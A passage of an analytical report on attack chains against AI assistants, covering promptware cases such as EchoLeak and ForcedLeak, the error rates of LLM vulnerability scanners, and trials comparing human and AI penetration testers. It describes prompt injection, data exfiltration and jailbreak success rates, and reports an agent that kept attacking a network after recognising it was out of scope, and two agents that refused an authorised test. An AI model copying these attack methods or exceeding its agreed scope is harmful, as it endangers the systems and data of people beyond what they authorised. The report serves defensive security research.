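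The stages of an attack also don't correspond one to one with the weaknesses it exploits. Brodt and colleagues list EchoLeak with four stages, but three of the four weaknesses described above helped only with one stage, getting the data out. They count persistence as a stage because the e-mail stays in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it. This form of persistence is much weaker than corrupting an agent's memory, but each counts as one stage.

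A longer chain does not necessarily do more harm. A three-stage attack on the coding agent Devin let the attacker run programs of their choice on the agent's machine. In another three-stage attack, a document uploaded to Notion AI exposed personnel data. Ranking by number of stages would put both below EchoLeak, even though control of a machine, as in the Devin attack, can let an attacker start a new chain from there.

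Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown more complex. None of their three incidents from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and January 2026. The difference between 2023 and the later years is consistent with the spread of assistants with memory and tools, which give attackers more to exploit. But three incidents are very few, and the later increase, from 58% to 71%, is small for samples of this size. It would have disappeared if two more of the 12 incidents in 2024 had had four or more stages.

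The framework is more useful for finding gaps in defences. Brodt and colleagues reviewed countermeasures and found that developers had paid much more attention to the first two stages than to most of the later ones. They found three types of defence against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance. They advise companies to assume that an attacker's text will sometimes reach the model, and to limit what can follow. However, all the measures they class as preventing an attack outright also make the product noticeably less useful.

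Simple defences can break some links in these chains. In ForcedLeak, which Noma Security found in Salesforce's Agentforce, the attacker's text entered through a web form and could cause the agent to reveal customer records. Brodt and colleagues list four stages in the attack. The agent could send data only to approved internet domains, but one of these had expired, and anyone could buy it for $5. An automated check for expired domains could probably have found that weakness, though no source reports trying one. The check wouldn't have revealed the whole chain, but renewing the domain would have stopped an attacker from using it to receive data.

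### Which attacks get published

Brodt and colleagues describe their 36 cases as "prominent" and give no rule for selecting them. According to their references, Rehberger published 12 of the cases and security companies published 15. Another three come from research by Nassi, one of the paper's authors, and all are among the nine that included five stages. A few researchers therefore have a large effect on the totals, and a change in what they chose to study could be mistaken for a change in what attackers can do.

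Researchers who find serious flaws should publish them once the vendor has fixed them, and companies can reasonably advertise their skill. But the incentives favour publishing striking attacks. Aim Labs, for example, uses its page about EchoLeak to promote a product that it says protects against this type of flaw.

Published cases can make attack chains look more common than they are if testers publish a larger share of chains than of other flaws. Suppose testers find 1,000 flaws in AI products in a year, and only ten are attack chains. If they publish 80% of the chains and 1% of the other flaws, readers will see eight chains and about ten single flaws. Chains will appear to make up nearly half of all flaws, when they make up 1%. These numbers are invented. Nobody has published the real ones, so the bias could be larger or smaller. Vendors could help by publishing how many flaws they repair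 and how many of those needed more than one weakness.

Researchers demonstrating an attack can choose the target's settings, use test accounts and stop once they have shown that the data can leave, while criminals have to reach a real victim, avoid detection and make money from what they take. Microsoft reported no known use of EchoLeak against customers, so the case shows that the chain worked, but not that any criminal would have preferred it to an ordinary phishing e-mail.

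Brodt and colleagues describe the case of Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, as the first real-world financial impact of promptware. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa to hand over about $47,000 on the 482nd attempt. Freysa was a public contest with the money as the prize, so the organisers wanted people to keep trying. The case is good evidence that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, but weak evidence about products that limit attempts or block suspicious accounts.

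Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how a group of outsiders also used a chain to reach a model that Anthropic had restricted. The chain began with a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source tool, which led to a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. Information from that breach helped the group guess where Anthropic had put the model online.

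None of those steps required tricking a model with a prompt. A scanner that sends prompts to Claude Mythos could not have found the chain, and a test limited to Anthropic's own systems would have missed its first two steps. Brodt and colleagues' definition of promptware also excludes the chain, because it covers only attacks that begin with a prompt and exploit the model. Their figures therefore don't measure how often attackers bypass the model.

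## What automated scanners of language models detect and miss

A scanner that sends test prompts to a language model can make thousands of attempts in one run, but it can be wrong about which ones succeeded. Even when its verdicts are correct, its report doesn't show what an attacker could do by combining several successful attempts.

### How the scanners work

One of the most widely used scanners is garak, an open-source, NVIDIA-supported program described in *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024). Its "probes" send prompts to a model and its "detectors" check the replies, much as the network scanner Nmap sends packets to machines and analyses what comes back. Each probe tests for one kind of failure, such as following injected text, repeating training data or recommending software packages that don't exist. By late 2025 garak had 33 categories of probe, according to *Uncovering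 Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025).

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) found the same basic design in four scanners. Each scanner's test suite pairs attacks with evaluators, and either the attack or the evaluator can be fixed or use a language model.

| | Fixed | Using a language model |
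|---|---|---|
| Attack | Sends prompts from a stored list | Writes prompts during the test, sometimes in response to the target's last reply |
| Evaluator | Looks for particular words or patterns | Reads the reply and decides whether the attack succeeded |

Fixed prompts make a test easy to repeat after every change to a product, and the list of prompts can be very broad. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA as saying that it uses garak as a "highest-priority assessment" of models before release and that garak covers far more than manual testing could. The paper still gives NVIDIA no credit for open-ended red teaming by outsiders, because garak catalogues known types of weakness and the criterion requires experts who look for new ones.

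Scanners are also better than people at estimating how often a failure occurs. A red teamer who gets one bad reply knows only that the failure can happen. If a scanner makes 1,000 independent attempts and 20 succeed, the true rate is probably between 1% and 3%, provided the evaluator judged the replies correctly. Small samples are much less informative. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) reports a comparison of six models in which garak ran 35 probes, sampling each three times. A prompt that works 10% of the time would fail on all three tries in about 73% of cases.

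### When two success rates can be compared

Companies often want to know whether a new version of a model is safer than the old one, or which of two models to buy. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that attack success rates often can't be used to decide this, because researchers count successes differently. In one published comparison, a new attack method scored 89% and an established one 31%, but the new method got 392 tries at each request while the established one was scored on a single reply. An attack that works on 1% of tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392.

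Chouldechova and colleagues then gave harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, without using any attack method. They sent each request 50 times, using a setting that makes replies very random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. This is close to the 88% that another team had reported for the best of 17 specialised attack methods, although the two teams used different evaluators.

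Derczynski and colleagues call it "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because users customise each run and a failure that matters in one product may not matter in another. That is too strong for a developer who compares two versions of one product with identical settings, though the comparison still depends on the evaluator making the same mistakes with both versions.

### The 2024 comparison of four scanners

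Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu ran garak, Giskard, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against four language models, using about 5,000 prompts. They labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the scanners' verdicts. All four scanners made notable errors. Garak did worst, with an error rate of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks, and PyRIT's evaluators were the most reliable. The study tested versions from the second half of 2024, and all four tools have changed since.

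The scanners also reported very different jailbreak success rates against GPT-4o: 55% for garak, 49% for CyberSecEval, 9% for PyRIT and 8% for Giskard. The evaluators' margins of error are too small to explain this gap, so much of it must come from differences between the scanners' attacks. A customer who is told that a model resists 92% of jailbreaks therefore learns little without knowing which jailbreaks were tested.

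The mistakes were often simple. One evaluator treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another missed a success because the reply lacked a colon that the rule expected. Evaluators that used a language model failed in less predictable ways. One identified part of a reply as harmful but counted the whole reply as a refusal because another part refused. In another case, the scanner invented a requirement that the assistant offer users a way to report problems, then marked a good refusal as a failure.

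### How errors can cancel out

An evaluator can get the total almost right while being wrong about many individual attempts. Suppose a scanner makes 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed. The evaluator misses 37 of those successes, in line with the worst error rate from 2024, and counts 45 of the 900 failures as successes. It therefore reports 108 successes.

| | Evaluator reports success | Evaluator reports failure | Total |
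|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 63 | 37 | 100 |
| Attack failed | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Over 1,000 attempts, the scanner reports a success rate of 10.8%, close to the true 10%. But 45 of its 108 reported successes are false, and it misses 37 real ones. Its evaluator labels 918 attempts correctly, while an evaluator that labeled every attempt a failure would get 900 right.

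Chouldechova and colleagues give the general rule. The expected reported rate is

(share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

which here is 0.63 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.108. The agreement with the true rate is a coincidence of these particular numbers. If a repair cuts the real successes from 100 to 20 and the evaluator's error rates stay the same, the scanner will report about 13 real successes and 49 false ones, or 62 in all. The repair stopped 80% of the successful attacks, but the reported rate fell by only 43%. A model that resisted every attack would still score 5%.

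An evaluator's errors can also differ between models, which distorts comparisons. In another of their examples, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the evaluator is 80% accurate on both. It reports a success rate of 60% for the first and 46% for the second, because it counts more failed attacks as successes on the first and overlooks more successful attacks on the second.

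A tester who knows both error rates can calculate how many attempts succeeded, but not which ones. Attack-chain thinking depends more on knowing which ones, because one of the 37 successes the scanner missed might be a reply in which an assistant revealed the names of its internal functions, which a red team would want for its next step. Rereading the 108 reported successes would remove the false ones but find none of the missed ones, so the tester should also read a random sample of the reported failures. In this example, a sample of 100 would contain about four real successes on average.

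### Better evaluators and their limits

The problem remained after two years of development. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team at Fujitsu, tested a newer version of garak on three models and collected about 23,000 replies across 25 categories of attack. Both garak's own evaluators, most of which follow fixed rules, and a general-purpose language model judged each reply. Their verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories and on more than half in six. In a category that tests whether a model will make false claims, they differed on 97%.

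Disagreement alone doesn't show which evaluator is wrong, so the researchers had another language model check the replies in those 22 categories. Garak's evaluators agreed with that model 72% of the time and the general-purpose judge agreed with it 89% of the time, although garak's simple rules did better in four categories. "Accuracy" here means agreement between programs, and two language models may make the same mistakes. The first author also labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with the checking model on 93%, which provides some human evidence for its labels. The 72% can't be compared with the 37% from 2024 to measure progress, because the models, attacks and measures all differ.

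A scan cost between $14 and $15, and using the language model only in the categories where it helped most raised accuracy to 88.6% for another $1.66. Using it in every category cost $5.25 and gained less than one percentage point more. A company therefore saves very little money by relying on garak's default evaluators.

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, are much more pessimistic about language models as judges. They compared four judges with 6,642 human labels, covering five attack methods on four models, and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. However, people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any evaluator can recognise and made the sample unusually hard, so the result doesn't give the error rate of an ordinary scan.

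A scanner's list of successes consists entirely of flagged replies. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless. So many harmless replies were flagged partly because some attack methods make many attempts. Best-of-N, for example, tried up to 10,000 variations of a request. Ten thousand harmless replies will produce about ten false successes if a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000. Repetition helps attackers, as the Freysa contest showed, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

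### What stored prompts leave out

Even a perfect evaluator would judge only the replies to prompts the scanner sent. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that following a set plan can make a test "brittle" and covers only a small part of what people could type. They therefore gave garak some adaptive probes, including one that uses a small language model to continue a conversation based on the target's replies. In an early trial, this probe drew toxic replies from all seven models tested, at rates from 1% to 27%.

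Adapting the attack matters most when a developer has built a defence to stop known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that fixed tests had overstated the strength of defences that adaptive attackers then defeated.

Stored prompts can also exaggerate a problem. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities from a published test set, all supposedly asking for something that OpenAI's policy forbids. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven and clearly would not in two. The scanner counts answers to the harmless questions as successful attacks, even though the model is right to answer them. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, point out that a success rate for a banking chatbot can also mislead if the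 prompts have nothing to do with banking.

### A precedent from web security

Website scanners had similar difficulties long before. Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010), in *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, built a photo-sharing site with 16 deliberate flaws and ran eleven scanners on it, some free and some costing tens of thousands of dollars. Even with their results combined, the scanners missed eight of the flaws. A group of students with average security skills found all but one of the 16.

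Some scanners failed to report attacks that had worked. One guessed the administrator's password and logged in, but apparently didn't detect that the login had succeeded. Another planted a working attack in a comment.

More often, the scanners never reached the flaw. None could upload a picture unaided, so they couldn't test what happened afterwards. Five created user accounts, but only one used an account to visit the vulnerable pages behind the login. Users had to preview each comment and then confirm it. The preview page handled dangerous text safely, so most scanners seem to have stopped testing there, although the flaw appeared after confirmation.

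One flaw the scanners missed let a customer apply a discount coupon repeatedly until the order cost nothing. Each request was valid and each page worked as designed. To see the flaw, a tester has to know what a coupon is for and what the shop would lose.

The test used one site with flaws the researchers had chosen, and web scanners have improved since 2010, so the share of flaws missed is weak evidence about current products. The reasons the scanners missed them also apply to AI assistants. If an assistant can open customer records only after a user has signed in and asked about an order, a scanner that sends isolated prompts may never reach that stage. The retailer's excessive database permission resembles the coupon flaw, because the database is doing what its settings allow.

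### Scanning the product around the model

Derczynski and colleagues, who built garak, write that it doesn't deal with problems in the wider system, such as "insufficient access controls", and recommend using it alongside other security tools. In the retailer's case, garak with a flawless evaluator could have measured how often the assistant followed injected text, but not how many records the assistant's database account could read.

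Planting a fake customer record, like the planted secret that might have exposed EchoLeak, would also make leaks easier for the evaluator to detect, because text matching can find a known name very reliably unless the model disguises it. But someone must first decide that leaked records are the harm to look for, so the scanner would be automating a test that came from attack-chain thinking.

Newer scanners examine the tools that AI agents use. Many agents reach their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a test with 120 deliberately malicious servers, ten for each of 12 attack types. One scanner, mcp-scan, detected only four of the 120 servers. A second, which used an AI agent to inspect the servers, also had limited success. Because the researchers generated the servers, the scanners' detection rates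 may differ for servers that criminals write.

Scanners also give conflicting results on real products. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skills listed for OpenClaw, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the skills (39%), but all three flagged only 446 (0.7%). The scanners look at different features, and nearly all the flags from the one that uses a language model meant "suspicious", not "malicious", so the disagreement partly reflects different criteria for a warning.

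*SkillSecurer* (2026) planted prompt injections in skills and tested scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent on them. A scanner might flag a skill for an unrelated reason, so a language model judged whether each warning matched the planted injection. Human reviewers agreed with 52 of the 64 judgments they checked.

Some scanners have begun to look for combinations of weaknesses instead of testing only one at a time. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) presents SCAN-MCP, which reads the source code of an MCP server, works out how the server's tools depend on one another and uses a language model to propose attacks that combine several of them. Fixed checks reject attacks that don't fit the code, and people can try selected attacks from the rest in an isolated environment. This resembles the automatic attack graphs of 2002, but a language model does some of the work that analysts did by hand.

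A scanner can still assess only the material it reads. A server's source code may show that one tool fetches customer records and another sends e-mail, a combination that could be used to steal data. But the code may not show the permissions and procedures of the company that uses the server.

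## Trials of human testers against automated ones

Researchers have compared human and automated testers by having both attack the same target, either a language-model puzzle or a computer network. The automated testers did better on the puzzles. Which group did better on networks depends on whether testers are scored on how many flaws they find or how far they get.

### The Dreadnode puzzles

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed records from Crucible, a website where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. They work for Dreadnode, the company that runs the site. The records cover 400 days ending in March 2025, during which 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 language-model puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the user had to make a model reveal a "flag", a secret string of text it was told to protect. Users could type into a chat window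 or write a program to send prompts automatically.

About 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the puzzles they tried. They solved 69.5% of puzzles when they automated at least part of the work, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, although on many of them only a handful of users had automated anything.

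The researchers inferred from the records whether users worked manually or used automation. They divided each user's attempts on a puzzle into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. For the clearest cases, they used simple rules. They counted a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 attempts, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. They used a statistical classifier to find other sessions that were likely automated, then used two language models to assess those. They classed 868 of 19,823 sessions as automated, but acknowledge that some of these were probably manual.

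How short sessions are counted may matter more. Someone who tries a puzzle three times out of curiosity and leaves counts as a manual failure, whereas writing a program takes some commitment. Users also chose their own method, and people who can program an attack probably know more about attacking models. Skill and persistence could therefore explain much of the gap.

The number of attempts could also explain why automated sessions succeeded more often. Manual sessions averaged eight attempts. Mulla and colleagues give an average of 472.5 for automated sessions, but 868 sessions of that length would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. Subtracting the manual attempts from the total leaves about 72 per automated session, still nine times the manual average. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would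 be about 15% in eight attempts and 77% in 72. The main advantage of a program may be that it can keep trying, as in one automated session that succeeded on its 614th attempt.

The results on speed are less reliable. Successful manual solvers took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes, a ratio of nearly eight, but the paper reports 5.2. It also gives a manual solving time for a puzzle that its results table shows nobody solved manually. Few users would write a program for a puzzle they could solve by hand in two minutes, so the quickest solutions would mostly be manual anyway.

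The puzzles also leave out most of attack-chain thinking. Each has a single target and a fixed goal, so users don't have to decide what is worth stealing. A few come closer to a real attack chain by connecting the model to a database or to tools that can run commands. In the hardest of these, users had to manipulate an AI agent into running commands that extracted protected information, and 14 of the 311 people who tried succeeded. The success rate was 6% with automation and 4% without, but so few people automated this puzzle that the 6% probably represents one person.

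Dreadnode's researchers later gave AI agents 70 Crucible puzzles, with ten tries at each for most models (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025, *AIRTBench*). The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43. It succeeded in 62% of its tries at prompt injection puzzles but only 26% of its tries at puzzles that required exploiting the system around the model. No model solved the hardest puzzle described above. Much stronger models have appeared since.

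Dawson and colleagues also report that agents were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard puzzles. However, the human times include any breaks between a user's first attempt and the solution. People took an average of 1,297 hours, or 54 days, to solve one puzzle, and presumably were not working on it for most of that time.

### The Stanford trial

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a large university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. All had the access of an ordinary student. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours' work.

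The Stanford-led team also built its own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model sends out other agents to investigate promising machines, and a separate module checks their findings before submission. The researchers ran one version that used only GPT-5 and another that used a mixture of models. Each ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

Every valid finding earned points for technical complexity and for impact:

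total score = sum over all findings of (complexity + impact)

The impact weights were 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. Complexity combined two ratings from 1 to 10, for how hard the flaw was to detect (*D*) and to exploit (*E*). A tester who exploited the flaw earned *D* + *E* for complexity, while one who only confirmed that it existed earned *D* − 0.2*E*. For example, one professional exploited a critical flaw rated 4 on both scales and earned 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 points. Confirming it without exploiting it would have earned 11.2.

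On the complexity scale, a flaw that a vulnerability scanner can detect scores 2, and one that requires chaining with another flaw scores at least 6. The researchers deliberately rewarded difficult exploits more than an ordinary penetration test would.

| Rank out of 15 | Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Complexity | Impact | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 67.4 | 44 | 111.4 |
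| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 41.2 | 54 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 45.0 | 45 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 21.8 | 64 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 24.2 | 29 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 12.6 | 26 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 10.6 | 13 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 7.4 | 12 | 19.4 |

The other seven professionals took the remaining places. Three more agents found nothing, because two refused the task and one stalled early. The winner depends on the scoring formula. By impact alone, the professional in fourth place would have come first, and ARTEMIS with mixed models would still have been second.

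Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings, while ARTEMIS raised more false alarms. It once reported that a default password had worked because the server returned a success code, but the server had sent it back to the login page. Evaluators in language-model scanners make similar mistakes.

ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run with GPT-5 and $59 with mixed models. Lin and colleagues compare this with $60 an hour for a professional, which matches the average American penetration tester's salary of about $125,000 a year. But the $18 version came seventh, and the $59 version, which came second, cost about as much as a professional at that rate. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the staff who watched the agents throughout. The researchers paid their own professionals up to $200 an hour, however, which is far more than either version cost.

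### Breadth and depth on the university network

The simpler agents, Codex and CyAgent, mostly reported flaws of the kind a scanner finds, sometimes after one extra step such as confirming that a service allowed anonymous access. Lin and colleagues write that these agents then lost track of the larger goal. ARTEMIS went further, but it tended to submit a finding and move on, whereas the best professionals more often used a first foothold to get deeper into the network. On one remote-control device, ARTEMIS reported minor configuration faults but missed a flaw that gave control of a Windows machine. Eight of the ten professionals found that flaw.

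This is the trial's most relevant result for attack-chain thinking, but it comes from observations in recordings and logs, not a count of completed chains. Part of the difference also came from the agent's tools. ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces, which the remote-control device required. However, its reliance on text commands helped it break into an old server that the professionals had abandoned when their browsers would not load its page.

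ARTEMIS was also better at following up several leads at once. One professional noticed a promising directory server and never went back to it, while ARTEMIS would immediately send an agent to investigate such a lead. To see why ARTEMIS had missed certain flaws, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version different levels of hint about four that people had found. It found each one with at least one level of hint, which suggests it had more trouble recognising an opportunity than exploiting one.

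The trial also gives reason to doubt that puzzle scores predict success in longer attacks. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the puzzles with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with the simpler CyAgent, a difference that could be chance. On the university network, the same model came seventh with ARTEMIS and last with CyAgent. Lin and colleagues attribute the larger gap on the network to ARTEMIS improving a model's planning, not its security knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one network run with each system.

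The university scanned its network every month with a commercial vulnerability scanner and set repair deadlines according to severity. Even so, every professional found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system or administrator privileges. This suggests a company can scan regularly and still have serious flaws that a skilled tester will find within days.

The researchers did not compare the testers' findings with the scanner's reports, so the trial doesn't show that the scanner missed these flaws. The scanner might have reported some that the university had not yet repaired, or it might not have covered every machine. Several of the critical flaws had a detection rating of 2, meaning that a scanner could detect them. Others were default passwords, which many scanners can also check for. In those cases, the university may have needed faster repairs more than better testers.

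The trial has several other limits. Fifteen ranked entries are too few for a useful statistical test, and the trial lasted ten hours, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The winner had also studied the network from outside before the trial began. According to an appendix, the researchers designed a second version of ARTEMIS after studying how one of the professionals had worked on this network. If the ranked runs used that version, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the human testers.

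The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the trial can't show which testers would have escaped detection. The researchers asked for any valuable findings, without naming an attacker or a goal, which made this a penetration test and not a red team exercise. It tested an ordinary network, not an AI product, and newer models now outperform the ones it used.

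### Newer models and a controlled trial

In November 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues published *Beyond Automation*, a trial with a newer model and a better design. They recruited 40 testers, matched them in pairs by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to work with an AI coding agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Every tester had eight hours to attack an identical test network, with an outer zone facing the internet and internal networks that could not be reached directly from outside. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself. They used the same impact weights as Stanford but gave no points for complexity.

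| | People alone | People with the agent | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Found a flaw on an internal machine | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested something outside the agreed scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The agent alone reported more findings than the average of both groups, and more than most of the people who broke in. It still failed as an attacker, because it never got past the outer zone, where it spent its time on one web application. A tester who had also started with that application told the agent to switch to another when progress stalled, and got into the internal network that way.

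Random assignment makes this much better evidence than the Crucible records, because testers couldn't choose the method that suited them. It is strong evidence that this agent helped these testers on this network, but much weaker evidence about agents working alone, since the trial included only one run with one model. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since beaten the hardest test network built by the UK's AI Security Institute.

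Working with the same agent also made testers' approaches more similar. Of the 13 who reached the internal network with its help, 12 got in through the same application. Two testers without the agent got in through the network's gateway, which nobody with the agent managed to do. The group without the agent also found 16 flaws that the other group missed, 11 of them of high or critical severity, and one of its members had the best individual score in the trial. A company that commissions several tests might therefore want at least one team to work without AI, or with a different model.

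Other comparisons from 2026 also found people ahead in some respects. The security companies NetSPI and Synack tested 22 agent configurations on five web applications and compared the results with 425 human assessments. *AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that people beat the best agents by 23 percentage points. Both companies, however, sell testing by people. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in contests run by the training company Hack The Box, AI-assisted teams solved challenges faster, but the best human team solved more of them.

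*AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies, which found that agents lose track of passwords, login sessions and network routes between the stages of an attack. This may help explain why an agent can find many flaws and still fail to connect them. Unlike listing separate flaws, building an attack chain requires the agent to keep track of these details.

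### People and automation working together

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out, but their own figures don't clearly support this. Users who relied entirely on automation solved 76.9% of their puzzles, while those who mixed automated and manual sessions solved 63.1%. Mixing the two may not have caused the lower rate, though. A user whose program works at once has no need to try anything else, so the mixed group probably contains more people who were already struggling.

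For a more direct test, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran AI agents on the same 17 new challenges that student teams faced in a live hacking contest. The best agent solved 12 without help, at a cost of $96, and would have come second. Its developers then gave it occasional guidance on the five it had failed, and it solved two more, which would have put it in first place.

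One of those two shows that an agent may need little help. The agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, which its environment didn't have. A person told it to examine the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code. However, the developers already knew which challenges to revisit, and Tang and colleagues don't report giving the agent a second try without guidance, so some of the gain could have come from the extra attempt.

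People can also hold an agent back. Many students in the contest had an AI assistant, yet the best agent working alone beat most teams. Tang and colleagues attribute this more to vague instructions and missing context than to the models' reasoning. The result seems to conflict with the trial by Yu and colleagues, in which people got further with the agent than it did alone. The tasks may explain the difference. A contest challenge has a fixed answer, so an agent can tell when it has finished, whereas a tester on a network has to keep deciding which access is worth pursuing.

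Yu and colleagues' records show people making such decisions. The researchers counted 1,131 tester interventions in the agent's work, and the largest share, 31%, came during attempts to extend an attack from access already gained. In one case, the agent concluded that it had run out of options, but the tester asked it to look more widely and it eventually reached the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar conclusion and stopped.

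The agent also made it harder to keep to the rules of engagement. Testers who used it made 505 attempts on targets outside the agreed scope, while those without it made eight. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505, but the problem was widespread even without them. One tester chose a network from the agent's list of suggested next steps, and it happened to be out of scope. The agent treated the choice as permission and continued even after identifying the network as outside the original scope. Yu and colleagues sensibly recommend blocking such targets technically instead of relying on instructions or a supervisor's attention.

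Reviewers had to check 411 claimed findings from the group with the agent and 139 from the group without it. They rejected about 26% of the findings from the group with the agent and 19% of those from the other group. Most of the extra findings were therefore real, but reviewers also had to spend time on more false ones.

### Trials on AI assistants

None of these network trials tested an AI-enabled product. The closest comparison is in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which used 29 scenarios with simulated AI assistants that had tools such as e-mail. Attackers had to use indirect prompt injection to make the assistant take a particular harmful action. At least one human contestant succeeded in every scenario. An automated search, which used a language model to improve its attacks, succeeded in 69% of the scenarios with up to 800 queries per scenario.

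That comparison favours people, since a scenario could have hundreds of contestants, while the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. The result is close to a draw, given the small number of people and their varying effort between scenarios.

*Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that a newer automated attacker succeeded on the first attempt in 28.6% of tests against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with an average of 1.0% for human attackers. The human figure comes from a separate public contest, described by He and Zharmagambetov (2026) in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. *The Attacker Moves Second* warns against this kind of comparison because beginners and people who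 submit attempts in bulk can lower the human average. A company facing a skilled attacker needs to know how well the best people would do.

In both comparisons, an attack counted as successful if it got one assistant to take one harmful action. To complete the fraud ring's chain against the retailer, testers would also have to find the excessive database permission and get the records out without being stopped. Neither comparison tested whether people or programs are better at those further steps.

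## AI systems that carry out whole attack chains in test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested whether AI agents can chain weaknesses without a person's help. It puts them into cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising or measuring attacks and defence, and records how far they get. Models from 2024 barely got started, but by December 2026 agents had broken through the hardest range UK AISI had built. In the Stanford trial, by contrast, agents found flaws but seldom used one to get deeper into the network.

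### Counting steps

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two test networks. The Last Ones simulates a small company's network, and the attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and the attack on it has seven steps. In both, the agent starts with access to the network.

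An agent's score is the number of steps it completes, but while it works it learns only whether it has finished the whole attack (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). It has to judge for itself which discoveries are worth following up, as a human tester would. However, the designers built a complete attack chain into the range, whereas a red team attacking a real company can't be sure that one exists.

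GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. Both could read or write up to 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. On the industrial range, the newest of the seven models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

The steps vary in difficulty. The best single attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about six hours for those 22 steps and 14 hours for the whole attack. The remaining ten steps would therefore take the expert an average of about 48 minutes each, roughly three times as long as the others, so a step count can make an agent look closer to the goal than it is. These times are rough, and AISI later estimated 20 hours for the whole attack.

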